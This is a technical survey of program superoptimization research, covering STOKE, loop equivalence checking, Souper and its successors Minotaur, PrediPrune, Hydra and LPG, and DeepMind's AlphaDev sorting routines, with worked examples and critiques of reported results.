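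In the 2016 version of the experiments, STOKE ran on a single desktop processor for up to 15 minutes per benchmark. Its speed estimate ignores many details of a real processor, such as instructions that run at the same time, so it finished by timing the most promising fifth of its programs and returning the fastest.

STOKE's most impressive result was on the Montgomery kernel. STOKE started from 116 lines of unoptimized code and produced an 11-instruction version that was 16 lines shorter than GCC's and ran 1.6 times as fast. This version was also slightly faster than the one experts had written by hand for OpenSSL.

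Another benchmark takes a number x and returns the next value in the cycle a, b, c. The C code uses bit tricks to avoid branches, and GCC and Intel's compiler translated these tricks literally. STOKE replaced them with conditional moves, which copy a value only if a condition holds. On SAXPY, STOKE used instructions that process several numbers at once, which neither compiler had used.

On most benchmarks STOKE only matched the compilers. In the 2013 experiments it found a different algorithm for seven of the 28 benchmarks. Synthesis failed on three of the *Hacker's Delight* tasks, although the optimization phase still produced code comparable to the compilers'. On the linked-list benchmark, STOKE could improve only the body of the loop, so it couldn't remove some unnecessary memory accesses repeated on every pass.

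Schkufza and colleagues also used STOKE on floating-point code where the caller could tolerate a small error. Their reduced-precision versions of functions from Intel's handwritten numerical library ran up to six times faster than the originals. Solvers mostly couldn't verify these programs, so the researchers searched for the inputs with the largest error. This search can miss the worst input, so it is weaker evidence than a proof.

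### What can happen without the solver

STOKE's users can turn the solver off, as in the repository's tutorial, where the task is to count the 1-bits in a 64-bit number. STOKE uses 8 test cases to guide the search and another 1,016 to check the result. It replaces a loop with the single instruction popcnt, which cuts the running time of a small program from 1.05 to 0.13 seconds.

The tutorial warns that the tests must include numbers that need more than 32 bits. Otherwise STOKE sometimes chooses a version of the instruction that counts 1-bits only in the lower 32 bits. That version is wrong for 2^32, whose only 1-bit is in the upper half. Even a thousand held-out tests would miss this error if they all contained only small numbers.

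In *Evaluating STOKE*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Kowalewski (2022) reran four of the original benchmarks and compared the results with GCC's output. Kowalewski reports that STOKE cut the running time of the cycle through three values from 2.52 to 1.23 seconds. Counting 1-bits became 10 to 14 percent faster, a much smaller gain than the original paper claimed, and SAXPY and the linked list barely improved.

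The code that the thesis prints for the first of these is wrong, however. It has four instructions:

1. Set rax to zero.
2. Swap ecx, which holds c, with eax.
3. Set rdx to zero.
4. Shift rdx one place to the right.

The function returns whatever is in eax, so this code always returns c. None of the instructions reads x, although the correct answer depends on it. For example, if a, b and c are 1, 2 and 3 and x is 1, the reference returns 2 and this code returns 3.

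The thesis calls this "a really efficient solution" and doesn't mention the fault. If Kowalewski timed the code as printed, the largest speed-up in the study came from an incorrect program. Random tests would almost never reveal the fault, because the right answer is c unless x equals a or c. Bansal and Aiken had found the same weakness in tests of computations that compare two values. STOKE's solver would easily find a counterexample if the user had listed eax as a live output.

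Kowalewski also tried STOKE on new programs. It found nothing for two problems with loops, even after a combined 24 hours of searching. For a function that adds up the length of a travelling salesman route, it produced code, but the program crashed when it ran. Several configurations gave different candidates, and Kowalewski concludes that passing STOKE's tests didn't make them safe.

This crash is evidence against relying on tests, but it doesn't show a fault in the solver-based check, because the thesis doesn't report that the solver had approved the code. The function also contains a loop, and for code with loops the repository's standard solver check covers only paths up to a limited depth, two by default. Its approval therefore wouldn't have proved the code correct on longer paths.

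STOKE's developers describe it as a research prototype that isn't ready for production, and nobody is actively working on it. AlphaDev's developers later reimplemented STOKE's style of search to compare it with their own system.

### Proving that two loops are equivalent

A solver can't unroll a loop that may run any number of times, so proofs about such loops usually use induction. They rely on an invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts and, if true before a pass, is also true after it. Proving two loops equivalent requires an invariant that connects the variables of both.

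In *Data-Driven Equivalence Checking* (2013), Sharma, Schkufza and colleagues extended STOKE with a method that runs both programs on test cases, looks for relations that hold between the recorded values, and uses a solver to prove them. It was the first sound equivalence checker for loops in 64-bit x86 code. In *Conditionally Correct Superoptimization* (2015), the same researchers combined testing with solvers and other program analysis to verify code that contains loops and is correct only under a precondition.

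Unlike Kowalewski's experiments, this checker uses tests to guess invariants, which the solver must then prove for every input. If a guessed invariant is false, the proof fails, and the checker rejects the candidate program or tries another invariant. Poor tests can therefore make the checker reject a correct program, but they can't make it accept a wrong one.

The 2013 method assumed that each pass of one loop corresponds to one pass of the other, which isn't true of many fast loops. In *Semantic Program Alignment for Equivalence Checking* (2019), Churchill, Padon and colleagues give the example of two programs that flip every bit in an array of 32-bit numbers. The reference handles one number per pass, while the candidate handles two, after first handling a single number if the array's length is odd.

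For an array of five numbers, the reference runs its loop five times. The candidate flips the first number separately and then runs its loop twice. The ratio between the two counts isn't fixed, because n runs of the candidate's loop correspond to 2n runs of the reference's when the array's length is even and 2n + 1 when it is odd.

Churchill and colleagues solve this by comparing what the programs have done at each point. Their checker runs both on the same inputs and guesses a condition for matching their states. In this example, the condition is that both are about to process the same position in the array:

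array + 4 × i = array′

The left side is the reference's position, which is the start of the array plus four bytes for each of the i numbers it has processed. The right side is the candidate's pointer, which moves forward as the candidate runs. This matches the reference's state after one number with the candidate's state just before its loop. After that, two passes of the reference match one pass of the candidate.

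The checker then learns invariants from the matched states. The important ones here are that both programs have the same contents in memory and the same number of elements left, and that this number is even. The proof goes as follows:

1. Before the candidate's loop starts, either neither program has processed anything or both have flipped the first number. In both cases, the number left is even.
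2. If no numbers are left, both programs stop.
3. Otherwise at least two are left. The reference flips them in two passes and the candidate flips them in one, so memory is the same again and the number left is still even.

The solver also has to rule out every other combination of paths, such as one program stopping while the other continues. That can't happen here because both have the same number of elements left. The checker returns "unknown" if any of these steps fails for every condition it tries.

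Churchill and colleagues tested the method on 28 functions from a collection designed for vectorizing compilers, which produce code that processes several values with one instruction. They compared GCC's lightly optimized code for each function with heavily optimized code from both GCC and Clang, giving 56 pairs. The checker proved 55 pairs equivalent and ran out of time on the other.

For these proofs, the researchers replaced floating-point numbers with integers and added a precondition that different arrays don't overlap in memory. Five of the 55 proofs also assumed that no pointer into the rest of memory refers to the stack. The checker treated multiplication as an unknown function, as STOKE had. Its definition of equivalence also allows a program that crashes to match one that runs forever.

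The median proof took 45 hours of processor time, and the longest took 1,166 hours. At the price Churchill and colleagues paid for cloud computing, these proofs cost $0.45 and $11.66. That is cheap for a routine that will run billions of times, but the proofs are far too slow to repeat for every candidate in a search. The public version of the checker, *pldi19 equivalence checker*, runs on only one processor core and reproduces many, but not all, of the results.

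The checker also verified code already in use. The strlen function finds the length of a piece of text by looking for the zero byte at its end. The GNU C Library has a handwritten version that reads eight bytes at a time, and the library's test suite compares it with a simple version on selected inputs. Churchill and colleagues used the checker to prove, in 3.3 minutes on one core, that the two versions give the same result for every input.

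The fast strlen may read up to seven bytes beyond the end of the text. This is safe on x86 because the processor controls access to memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, and the eight-byte reads never cross a page boundary. A check that required both programs to read exactly the same addresses would have rejected this program.

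## Souper: solver-based synthesis inside a compiler

Souper works on LLVM's intermediate representation, an earlier stage than the finished machine code that STOKE works on. LLVM translates languages such as C++, Swift and Rust into this representation before it produces instructions for a particular processor, so an improvement at this stage can help programs in any of these languages on any processor. Later compiler passes can also build on the improvement. For example, if Souper proves that a condition is always false, LLVM can delete the code that would run only if the condition were true.

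Souper looks for missing *peephole optimizations*, rules that replace a few related instructions with more efficient ones. LLVM keeps most of its peephole optimizations in a pass called InstCombine. Two of the pass's thousands of rules turn X + X into a left shift of X by one place and −A + B into B − A (Bhat, Stefanesco and colleagues, 2026, *Toward A More Declarative InstCombine*). Compiler developers write these rules by hand in C++, and the pass has grown to more than 50,000 lines (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*). The rules are easy to get wrong. A randomized testing campaign cited in *Hydra* (Mukherjee and Regehr, 2024) found more bugs in LLVM's peephole optimizer than in any other part of the compiler.

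Peter Collingbourne built the first version of Souper at Google and then invited John Regehr of the University of Utah to work on it, as Regehr recounts in *Early Superoptimizer Results*.

### One expression from extraction to substitution

A simple example from Sasnauskas and colleagues involves three 64-bit integers, a, x and y. In C, the code might look like this:

`if (x < y) r = (a == x) & (a != y);`

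**Extraction.** Souper goes through the LLVM code and picks out each instruction that returns an integer. Here it picks the AND that produces r, which is a one-bit integer, and works backwards to collect the instructions that the AND depends on. Together they form the *left-hand side*, which serves as the reference:

r = (a = x) AND (a ≠ y)

The walk backwards stops at a value that comes from memory, from another function, or from an instruction Souper has no model for, such as a floating-point addition. Souper treats that value as a variable that could hold any value. It may miss an optimization that depends on where the value came from, but its proofs remain valid because they cover every possible value. Souper also never includes the same point in the program twice in one left-hand side, because an instruction in a loop can give a different result on each pass.

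**Path conditions.** As Souper walks backwards, it also crosses the branch that tests x < y. The program reaches the AND only if that test succeeds, so Souper records x < y as a *path condition*, a fact that must be true because of the branches the program has taken. The path condition acts as a precondition for the rewrite.

**Synthesis.** Souper next looks for a more efficient *right-hand side*, its name for a candidate. It first tries only a constant or an existing value, then allows one new instruction, then two, and so on. It uses an extended version of Gulwani and colleagues' counterexample-guided method, in which the solver also proposes the candidates by choosing how to connect the available instructions. In this example, Souper needs no new instructions because the left-hand side already computes the comparison a = x, which can serve as the right-hand side.

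**The solver's verdict.** To check this candidate, the solver looks for values that satisfy the following:

there are a, x and y such that x < y and ((a = x) AND (a ≠ y)) ≠ (a = x)

If a differs from x, both versions give false. If a equals x, then a is less than y, so a ≠ y is true and both versions give true. The solver therefore finds no counterexample, and Souper accepts the candidate.

Without the path condition, there is a counterexample in the last row of this table:

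| a | x | y | x < y | Left-hand side | Right-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 9 | true | false | false |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | true | true | true |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | false | false | true |

Sasnauskas and colleagues report that Souper finds no cheaper way to compute r when they leave the path condition out.

Souper can now use a = x in place of r, and LLVM deletes the AND and the second comparison if nothing else uses them. Souper stores the result to avoid repeating the search when the same left-hand side appears again. It also stores failures, since a search that runs until the time limit is slow to repeat. One cache lasts for a single run of the compiler, and another, in a Redis database, persists between runs.

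### Facts from branches that rejoin

A path condition holds on one branch, but useful facts often depend on what happened on several branches before they rejoined. One of the published examples is a function that sets two variables and returns their sum:

- If a condition c is true, x is 3z and y is z.
- Otherwise, x and y are both 2z.

The sum is 4z either way, so Souper replaces it with z shifted left by two places. But the solver needs a constraint that x and y come from the same branch. Without it, the solver could take x from the first branch and y from the second, making the sum 5z, and would reject the replacement. Souper therefore links the two choices to the point where the branches rejoin.

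Another function computes the remainder of a divided by 4. It adds 3, 2 or 1 to a if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2, and leaves a unchanged if the remainder is 3. It then returns the lowest two bits of the sum, which are always binary 11, or 3. Each branch is taken for only one remainder, but this is no longer a simple path condition after the branches rejoin. Souper records this as facts of the form "if the value came from this branch, the remainder was 0", which Sasnauskas and colleagues call *blockpcs*. With these facts, Souper can replace the function's result with the constant 3. Without them, the solver could set a to 0 and choose the branch that adds nothing, which gives 0.

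### Souper as an automatic pass

Souper can run as a pass inside LLVM, and Google's *Souper* repository includes a replacement for the Clang compiler that runs the pass automatically. In their experiments with this pass, Sasnauskas and colleagues let Souper insert only constants. Inserting new instructions might not make a program faster, because other code may still need the old ones. It may also force the program to compute values on paths that didn't need them. This version of Souper would therefore have left the comparison a = x unchanged.

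The researchers compiled LLVM and Clang, nearly three million lines of C++, with and without Souper:

| | Without Souper | With Souper |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the Clang binary | 67.2 MB | 64.3 MB |
| Compile time, empty cache | 13 minutes | 88 minutes |
| Compile time, full cache | 13 minutes | 14 minutes |

The binary was almost 3 MB (4.4 percent) smaller. Much of the saving appears to come from assertions, checks that programmers add to catch mistakes while a program runs. Souper proved that some of them could never fail, so LLVM could remove them. In a build of Clang without assertions, Souper saved only about 600 KB.

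The smaller Clang was also 2 percent slower at compiling C++, which the researchers couldn't explain. In 12 programs from SPEC CPU 2006, a standard benchmark collection, Souper examined about 126,000 distinct left-hand sides and found 898 optimizations. The results suggest that its changes can interact badly with LLVM's other optimizations. Five programs became faster and seven slower, and the overall score fell from 36.3 to 36.0, where higher is better. Seven programs also grew, because the new constants affected LLVM's decisions about inlining, which replaces a function call with a copy of the function's code. With inlining turned off, Souper made all 12 programs smaller.

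The cache reduces the compile time Souper adds to repeated builds. The researchers simulated a developer who rebuilt LLVM each morning in October 2016. The first build took about 86 minutes with Souper and a little over eight without it. After that, builds with Souper took just over a minute longer on average, because most of the code was the same from one day to the next.

### When a correct replacement breaks a program

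When the researchers compiled LLVM and Clang with Souper and ran the test suite, 92 of about 17,000 tests failed. All the optimizations that triggered these failures used blockpcs, which the researchers had turned off for the build in the table. In every failure they inspected, LLVM's source code had undefined behaviour. They believed this caused the failures but said they lacked strong evidence, so the fault may have been in Souper.

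Their explanation is plausible because refinement allows a candidate to do anything where the reference has undefined behaviour. A programmer may have relied on signed addition wrapping round, for example, and the program may have worked for years because LLVM happened to compile it that way. Souper uses this freedom to find more efficient code, so it can break such a program with a replacement that passes a correct check. Several SPEC programs also misbehaved until the researchers stopped Souper from exploiting undefined behaviour.

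Sasnauskas and colleagues also describe two causes outside the program. An earlier LLVM pass may wrongly introduce undefined behaviour that is harmless until Souper exploits it. The solver can also be wrong. One program misbehaved after Souper optimized it, and the researchers traced the fault to an incorrect answer from Z3, whose developers then fixed the bug.

Souper checks a candidate against the LLVM code it receives. If that code already has a fault, the check can't restore the behavior the programmer intended.

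### Suggestions that engineers implemented by hand

Souper can also give compiler developers a list of optimizations that their compiler misses. It finds far more than anyone could implement, so Sasnauskas and colleagues ranked them by how often they appeared in a program's code or how often they ran. They also favoured short left-hand sides, which are easier to recognize and more likely to occur elsewhere. To leave out optimizations that LLVM already had, they translated each left-hand side back into LLVM code and checked whether LLVM could improve it.

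LLVM's developers received ranked lists of Souper's suggestions in November 2014 and July 2015. One developer replied with a list of seven changes to LLVM that had come directly or indirectly from Souper's results. Other suggestions were correct but unwelcome. For example, Souper's test for whether a number is odd kept only the lowest bit, which takes one instruction instead of two. LLVM conventionally uses the two-instruction form, and its optimizer would have changed the code back.

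Microsoft's Visual C++ has a similar intermediate representation, so the team used Souper on the Windows kernel as well. They limited each left-hand side to five instructions and left out path conditions. Souper found a cheaper replacement for 935 of 15,846 distinct left-hand sides, with a limit of one minute each. The compiler already knew many of these, and the team implemented 40 of the remaining ones that occurred often. Two of the rewrites Souper found were:

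- (x OR 5) AND 4 becomes 4. In binary, 5 is 101, so the OR always sets the bit that the AND keeps.
- A test of whether an unsigned number is zero after a right shift by three places becomes a test of whether it is less than 8.

The team wrote a general version of each rule by hand and checked it with Alive, the predecessor of Alive2, before adding it to the compiler. The new rules shrank the Windows kernel by a few kilobytes, about 0.1 percent, and a whole build of Windows 10 by about 300 KB, or 0.02 percent.

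### Minotaur: vectors, memory and floating point

Souper's language has only 51 instructions, all for integers. Souper can't optimize loops as a whole, memory accesses, floating-point arithmetic or vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. The owner archived the public GitHub repository on 30 October 2025 and it is now read-only, according to a notice on a mirrored copy of the project's page, *Souper*.

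*Minotaur* (Liu, Mada and Regehr, 2023) extended the approach to vectors, floating point and some memory accesses. It also extracts pieces of code without loops, though they can come from inside a loop. For example, the compression program gzip replaces full stops in a file name with underscores. LLVM's code for this reverses a block of 32 characters, compares each with a full stop and then reverses the results. Minotaur's version omits both reversals, which are unnecessary, and takes three micro-operations (the internal steps into which a processor splits its instructions) instead of 13.

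Minotaur uses Alive2 to check its candidates, but Alive2 had no definitions for many of the vector instructions on x86 processors. Liu and colleagues added 165 of them and compared each definition with the results of running the real instruction on random inputs. These tests exposed 14 bugs, 11 of them in the definitions. One definition gave the wrong average when the sum of two numbers overflowed. The rounded average of 100 and 200 is 150, but if the sum wraps around at 8 bits, the result is 22. Because Alive2 relies on these definitions, a mistake like this could have made it accept incorrect code.

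On an Intel processor, Minotaur made the C version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, 7.3 percent faster on average. It sped up programs from SPEC CPU 2017 by 1.5 percent. Compiling the SPEC programs took about 39 hours with an empty cache, compared with three minutes for Clang. With a full cache, it took 3 percent longer than Clang.

In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the solver instructions up to seven steps back from the one they wanted to optimize. The number of optimizations peaked at six steps and then fell because the solver timed out more often. They chose a limit of four steps.

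LLVM's developers also implemented some of Minotaur's suggestions by hand. Liu and colleagues reported ten missing floating-point optimizations, and the developers had implemented five by the time of the paper. One replaced the test x − y > 0 with x > y.

### PrediPrune: fewer candidates for the solver

Later versions of Souper list candidates and check each one with the solver, which wastes a lot of time. In the data that Ishimwe and colleagues collected to train PrediPrune, their neural-network filter, only 8.3 percent of 641,758 candidates were correct. PrediPrune compares features of the original code and the candidate, such as how many operations they share, and estimates the chance that the candidate is correct. It discards the candidate if that chance is below one in 10,000.

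Ishimwe and colleagues tested it on up to 2,000 left-hand sides from each program in SPEC CPU 2017, with at most five minutes for each left-hand side and five seconds for each candidate. They compared it with Dataflow, an older filter that uses program analysis. With no saved results from earlier runs, the totals were:

| | Hours | Successful optimizations |
|---|---|---|
| Souper alone | 654 | 1,042 |
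| With Dataflow | 363 | 1,087 |
| With PrediPrune | 627 | 948 |
| With both | 320 | 963 |

Most of the 51 percent saving comes from Dataflow. Adding PrediPrune cuts the time by another 12 percent but loses 124 optimizations, although the average reduction in estimated cost is 42 percent with or without it. Ishimwe and colleagues ran each left-hand side separately because Souper sometimes crashed.

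### Hydra: turning one rewrite into a rule

Souper's rewrites are specific to particular constants and bit widths. After finding a replacement for multiplication by 2,048 in 64-bit code, it still has to search again for multiplication by 32, or for the same multiplication in 32-bit code, so the Microsoft team had to generalize the rules by hand.

Mukherjee and Regehr built Hydra to do this automatically. One of their examples starts with a replacement that Souper might find after a branch has established that y isn't zero:

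(y − 42) × 2048 becomes (y − 42) shifted left by 11

Hydra turns it into a rule in five steps:

1. It removes what the proof doesn't need. The condition on y is irrelevant, and a new variable z can stand for y − 42 or any other expression.
2. It looks for a smaller version that the solver can check quickly. With 4-bit numbers, z × 2 becomes z shifted left by 1.
3. It replaces the constants with symbols, so that z × C becomes z shifted left by D, and works out that D should be log2(C).
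4. It adds the precondition that C is a power of two. For C = 3, no single shift gives the right answer.
5. It tries to prove that the rule works for numbers of any width.

Hydra can then produce C++ code for an LLVM pass that applies the rule by matching patterns, without calling a solver during compilation. In one test on SPEC CPU 2017, the ten most frequently used rewrites from Souper matched 18,695 times. After Hydra generalized Souper's rewrites, the top ten matched 442,860 times, nearly 24 times as often. These counts measure how widely the rules apply, not how much faster the programs run.

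Mukherjee and Regehr report that Hydra generalized 75 percent of the specific missed optimizations they collected from LLVM's issue tracker. It handles only integers.

### Language models that propose the general rule

Liao and colleagues gave the same task to language models. Their system, LPG, prompts a model to replace constants with symbols, replace parts of the expression with new variables, weaken the preconditions and extend the rule to other widths. Alive2 checks each proposal, and a separate tool checks that the new code needs fewer micro-operations. If a proposal fails in the first stage, LPG sends the counterexample or error message back to the model for another attempt.

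Using Google's Gemini 3 Pro preview, LPG generalized 90 of 102 optimizations from LLVM's issue tracker, including 12 of 16 floating-point cases and 4 of 5 involving memory. On the 81 integer cases, LPG succeeded on 74 and Hydra on 35. Among the cases both could handle, LPG's rule was strictly more general in 22 and Hydra's in 2.

One of those cases starts from the fact that 16 AND (2 shifted left by x) is nonzero only when x is 3. Hydra's rule covers any two powers of two where the first is eight times the second, so x is still 3. LPG's rule covers any two powers of two and calculates x from the positions of their 1-bits. If the first number is 32 instead of 16, LPG's rule gives 4, while Hydra's doesn't apply.

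Liao and colleagues' comparison may overstate LPG's lead. When they ran Hydra on the 40 optimizations from its original evaluation, it generalized 23, or 57.5 percent, but Mukherjee and Regehr had reported 75 percent. LPG generalized 36. The models may also have seen the solutions to older issues during training, so Liao and colleagues collected another 62 optimizations reported after the models' training data ended. LPG succeeded on 54 of them. On the 41 integer cases, LPG succeeded on 38 and Hydra on 12.

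LPG found rules for between 28 and 53 of the 62 newer optimizations, depending on which of four versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 it used.

Floating-point rules need particularly careful preconditions. One optimization replaces the test 2x − 1 = 0 with x = 0.5. Generalizing it to replace 2x + C = 0 with x = −C/2 is wrong if C is the smallest positive number the format can represent. Half of that number rounds to zero, so when x is zero the new test is true but the original is false. LPG's rule requires that C be finite and that halving C and then doubling the result give C back.

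LPG also generalized a missed optimization about which an LLVM maintainer had written, "I don't know how to generalize this specific fold." Liao and colleagues posted LPG's rule in the discussion, and the maintainer agreed that it was correct and general.

However, LPG can accept a rule that hasn't been proved for the original code. Alive2 can check only specific widths, so for a rule meant to cover many widths, LPG tries each one up to 64 bits. If a check runs out of time in the first stage, LPG halves the widths and tries again. It may therefore accept a rule for 64-bit numbers after Alive2 has proved only a 32-bit or 16-bit version. A rule that is correct at one width may be wrong at another. For example, the claim that a number has at most eight 1-bits is true of every 8-bit number but not of every 16-bit number.

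## AlphaDev: reinforcement learning as the search for sorting code

AlphaDev, a system from Google's AI company DeepMind, learns from its earlier attempts, whereas STOKE keeps proposing edits at random. AlphaDev uses reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) used AlphaDev to write routines that sort a handful of numbers, and LLVM's C++ library adopted three of them.

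### Why a large sort needs a small one

Sorting a million numbers involves sorting a few numbers many times. Quicksort, a common method, picks one number, moves smaller numbers to its left and larger ones to its right, and then does the same to each side. Once a piece has only a few numbers, a short dedicated routine sorts it faster. Mankowitz and colleagues estimate that programs call LLVM's routines for three, four and five numbers trillions of times a day.

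A good way to write such a routine is to follow a sorting network, a fixed list of pairs of positions. The code compares the numbers at each pair of positions and swaps them if they are out of order. For three numbers, it can compare the first and second, then the first and third, then the second and third. This turns 9, 8, 7 into 8, 9, 7, then 7, 9, 8, and finally 7, 8, 9.

On an x86 processor, each compare-and-swap takes four instructions. Here is the first one, with 9 in rax and 8 in rbx:

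| Instruction | Effect | rax | rbx | rdi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mov rdi, rax | Copy rax to rdi | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| cmp rbx, rax | Compare rbx with rax | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| cmovl rax, rbx | If rbx was less, copy it to rax | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| cmovl rbx, rdi | If rbx was less, copy rdi to it | 8 | 9 | 9 |

Three of these take 12 instructions. Loading the numbers from memory and storing them back takes six more, for a total of 18, the length of the human benchmark that AlphaDev had to beat.

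This code is branchless: it runs the same instructions whatever the numbers are. In code with branches, the processor guesses which way each branch will go and loses time when it guesses wrong, which happens often with random data. In *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries*, Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2015) found that sorting networks offer no real advantage if you count only comparisons and swaps. But quicksort ran significantly faster with them, because the code used conditional moves and the processor could work on several instructions at once. The general idea was known eight years before AlphaDev's results appeared.

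### The AssemblyGame

Mankowitz and colleagues turned writing a program into a single-player game, the AssemblyGame. The player starts with an empty program, and each move appends one instruction, such as a copy, a comparison, a conditional move or a jump. The game ends after a limited number of moves.

The state of the game consists of the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory after that program has run on a set of test inputs. After each move the player receives a reward for correctness and speed. The correctness part compares the program's output with the right answer on test sequences that cover every possible ordering. The speed part either penalizes each added instruction or uses the program's *latency*, the time it takes to run.

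The researchers also ruled out some moves by hand. For example, a program can't make two comparisons in a row, use a register it hasn't filled, or read the same memory location twice.

AlphaDev chooses its moves with a version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, shogi and Go:

1. A neural network looks at the state, gives each possible instruction a probability and predicts the total reward still to come.
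2. AlphaDev explores possible continuations, which form a tree. It starts with instructions that the network considers likely and gradually shifts towards those with the highest predicted reward.
3. It picks an instruction at random, favouring those it explored most often, and appends it to the program.
4. Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities match the choices the search made and its predictions match the rewards that followed.

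The next search therefore starts from better guesses. AlphaDev can also pass through many programs that don't yet sort anything, if the network predicts that they will lead to useful ones.

Timing a program reliably is slow. The researchers took 1,000 measurements across several machines, running the program on 10,000 random inputs for each one. They used the fifth percentile because interference from other work on the machine nearly always makes a program look slower than it is. AlphaDev couldn't do this for every program, so its network predicts correctness and latency separately. The search relies on the predicted latency, and AlphaDev had to time fewer than 0.002 percent of the programs it generated. Mankowitz and colleagues report that separate predictions worked substantially better than a single combined one.

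Training took up to two days. It used as many as 16 cores of Google's TPU chips, while up to 512 copies of the player ran on other TPUs.

### AlphaDev's programs

In the table below, sort 3 sorts exactly three numbers, while VarSort3 sorts any list of up to three. AlphaDev was minimizing the number of instructions:

| Routine | AlphaDev | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 17 | 18 |
| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 |
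| Sort 5 | 42 | 46 |
| VarSort3 | 21 | 33 |
| VarSort4 | 37 | 66 |
| VarSort5 | 63 | 115 |

The savings on the fixed sorts are small. AlphaDev saved one instruction on sort 3 because an earlier comparison has put two of the values in order. A later version saved three on sort 6, two on sort 7 and one on sort 8, with some help from correct but longer programs.

The variable sorts changed more. The human benchmark for VarSort4 checks how many numbers there are and then calls a separate sorting network for two, three or four. AlphaDev's version uses the same sort 3 code for three numbers and for four. If there is a fourth number, it then runs a simplified sort 4, which can be short because the first three numbers are already in order.

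### When a longer program is faster

Mankowitz and colleagues tested whether shorter programs were also faster by generating correct programs of different lengths and timing them. For sort 3 through sort 7, the correlation between length and latency was between 0.98 and 1.00. It was only 0.65 for VarSort3 and −0.02 for VarSort4. For VarSort5 it was −0.68, so longer programs tended to be faster.

A branchless program runs all its instructions on every input, so each extra instruction usually makes it slower. A program with branches runs only part of its code on each input. Writing separate code for lists of three, four and five numbers makes the program longer, but it may then run fewer instructions to sort each list.

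Running time depends on the kind of instructions as well as their number. AlphaDev's solution to a programming competition problem had 29 instructions, compared with 13 in the human solution, but took 12 percent less time because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

The researchers therefore also trained AlphaDev to minimize measured latency on the variable sorts. These are the results in clock cycles for 10,000 random inputs:

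| Routine | AlphaDev | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VarSort3 | 236,498 | 246,040 | 3.9% |
| VarSort4 | 279,339 | 294,963 | 5.3% |
| VarSort5 | 312,079 | 331,198 | 5.8% |

These reductions are far smaller than the reductions in length, which for VarSort4 and VarSort5 were more than 40 percent.

### Random search on the same task

To see what reinforcement learning contributed, Mankowitz and colleagues replaced it with a version of STOKE's random search that they adapted to sorting. This system, AlphaDev-S, had at least as much time and hardware as AlphaDev.

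When AlphaDev-S started from an empty program, it didn't find the shortest sort 3, sort 4 or sort 5, and it found no solution for the variable sorts. It explored up to 31 trillion programs, while AlphaDev explored at most 12 million. This difference suggests that AlphaDev's neural network directed the search well, but it overstates any saving in computation, because AlphaDev has to run the network to choose its instructions. Mankowitz and colleagues think random edits kept AlphaDev-S too close to its starting point.

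When AlphaDev-S started from a sorting network, it found programs as short as AlphaDev's for all three fixed sorts and used less computation. Mankowitz and colleagues point out that a nearly optimal starting program is a substantial advantage. Superoptimizers normally have this advantage because they always have a reference program to start from.

On the variable sorts, AlphaDev found faster programs than AlphaDev-S, even when AlphaDev-S started from a good program. However, AlphaDev optimized for predicted latency, while AlphaDev-S minimized program length because timing a program after every edit would have been too slow. The researchers timed AlphaDev-S's programs only at the end. Length was a poor proxy for speed on VarSort5, where shorter programs tended to be slower. AlphaDev's lead may therefore owe as much to its latency predictions as to its search method. Testing a random search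 guided by the same predictions would help separate the two effects.

### Programs with fewer than 17 instructions

Mankowitz and colleagues also claimed that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. They based this on a brute-force search of roughly 10^32 programs, which took more than three days even though they skipped many of them. Neri responded with two shorter programs in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023).

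The first program has 14 instructions and contains a loop. It puts the first two numbers in order and compares the larger one with the third. If the third is smaller, it swaps them and goes back to the start of the loop. The program is shorter than AlphaDev's but runs more instructions on the input 3, 2, 1, because it goes through the loop twice, for a total of 20 instructions.

Neri's second program has 15 instructions and no branches. It compares all three pairs, combines the results into a single number, and uses that number to look up each value's final position in a small table.

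But as printed, this second program sorts some inputs with negative numbers incorrectly. It takes signed integers but reads the result of each comparison from the carry flag, which is correct only for unsigned integers. It therefore treats −1 as 4,294,967,295 and sorts −1, 0, 1 into 0, 1, −1.

A company called mimicry used the same trick with the carry flag in *Faster Sorting Beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* (2023). Restricting the input to unsigned numbers saved three instructions. Its sort 3 program has 14 instructions for unsigned numbers and 17 for signed numbers, the same as AlphaDev's. With vector instructions, the company needed nine instructions for sort 3 and 12 for sort 4. The company tested this sort 4 itself and reports that it ran 43 to 69 percent faster than AlphaDev's.

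Engineers at mimicry devised the underlying method, which works out where every number belongs before moving any of them. AlphaDev builds its programs from copies, comparisons and conditional moves, and mimicry suggests that this instruction set limited AlphaDev to moving individual numbers after each comparison. More training can't help a search find a program that needs an instruction outside its set.

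Neri's fault affects only the second counterexample. The program with the loop uses signed comparisons, so it still disproves the claim about 17 instructions unless the claim excludes loops.

Neri also wrote sort 3 as three compare-and-swaps in ordinary C++. Recent compilers turned this into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's program, but AlphaDev's took 6 to 29 percent longer in Neri's tests. Neri says that someone had very likely written this version before.

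### Finding every shortest program

*Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) largely settled the question of length. It allowed only copies, comparisons and conditional moves between registers, and presumed that DeepMind's brute-force search had done the same. Under this restriction, the shortest sort 3 program has 11 instructions, or 17 counting loads and stores. DeepMind's claim is therefore right for this instruction set, but Neri's programs use instructions outside it. DeepMind doesn't seem to have published a reply to Neri.

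Ullrich and Hack didn't use machine learning. Their search builds programs one instruction at a time and tracks what each partial program does to every ordering of the inputs: six orderings for three numbers, 24 for four and 120 for five. It drops a partial program in any of these cases:

- The program has overwritten a number without keeping a copy, so no later instruction can bring it back.
- At least one ordering would need more instructions than the length limit allows.
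- Another partial program of the same length or shorter has the same effect on every ordering.

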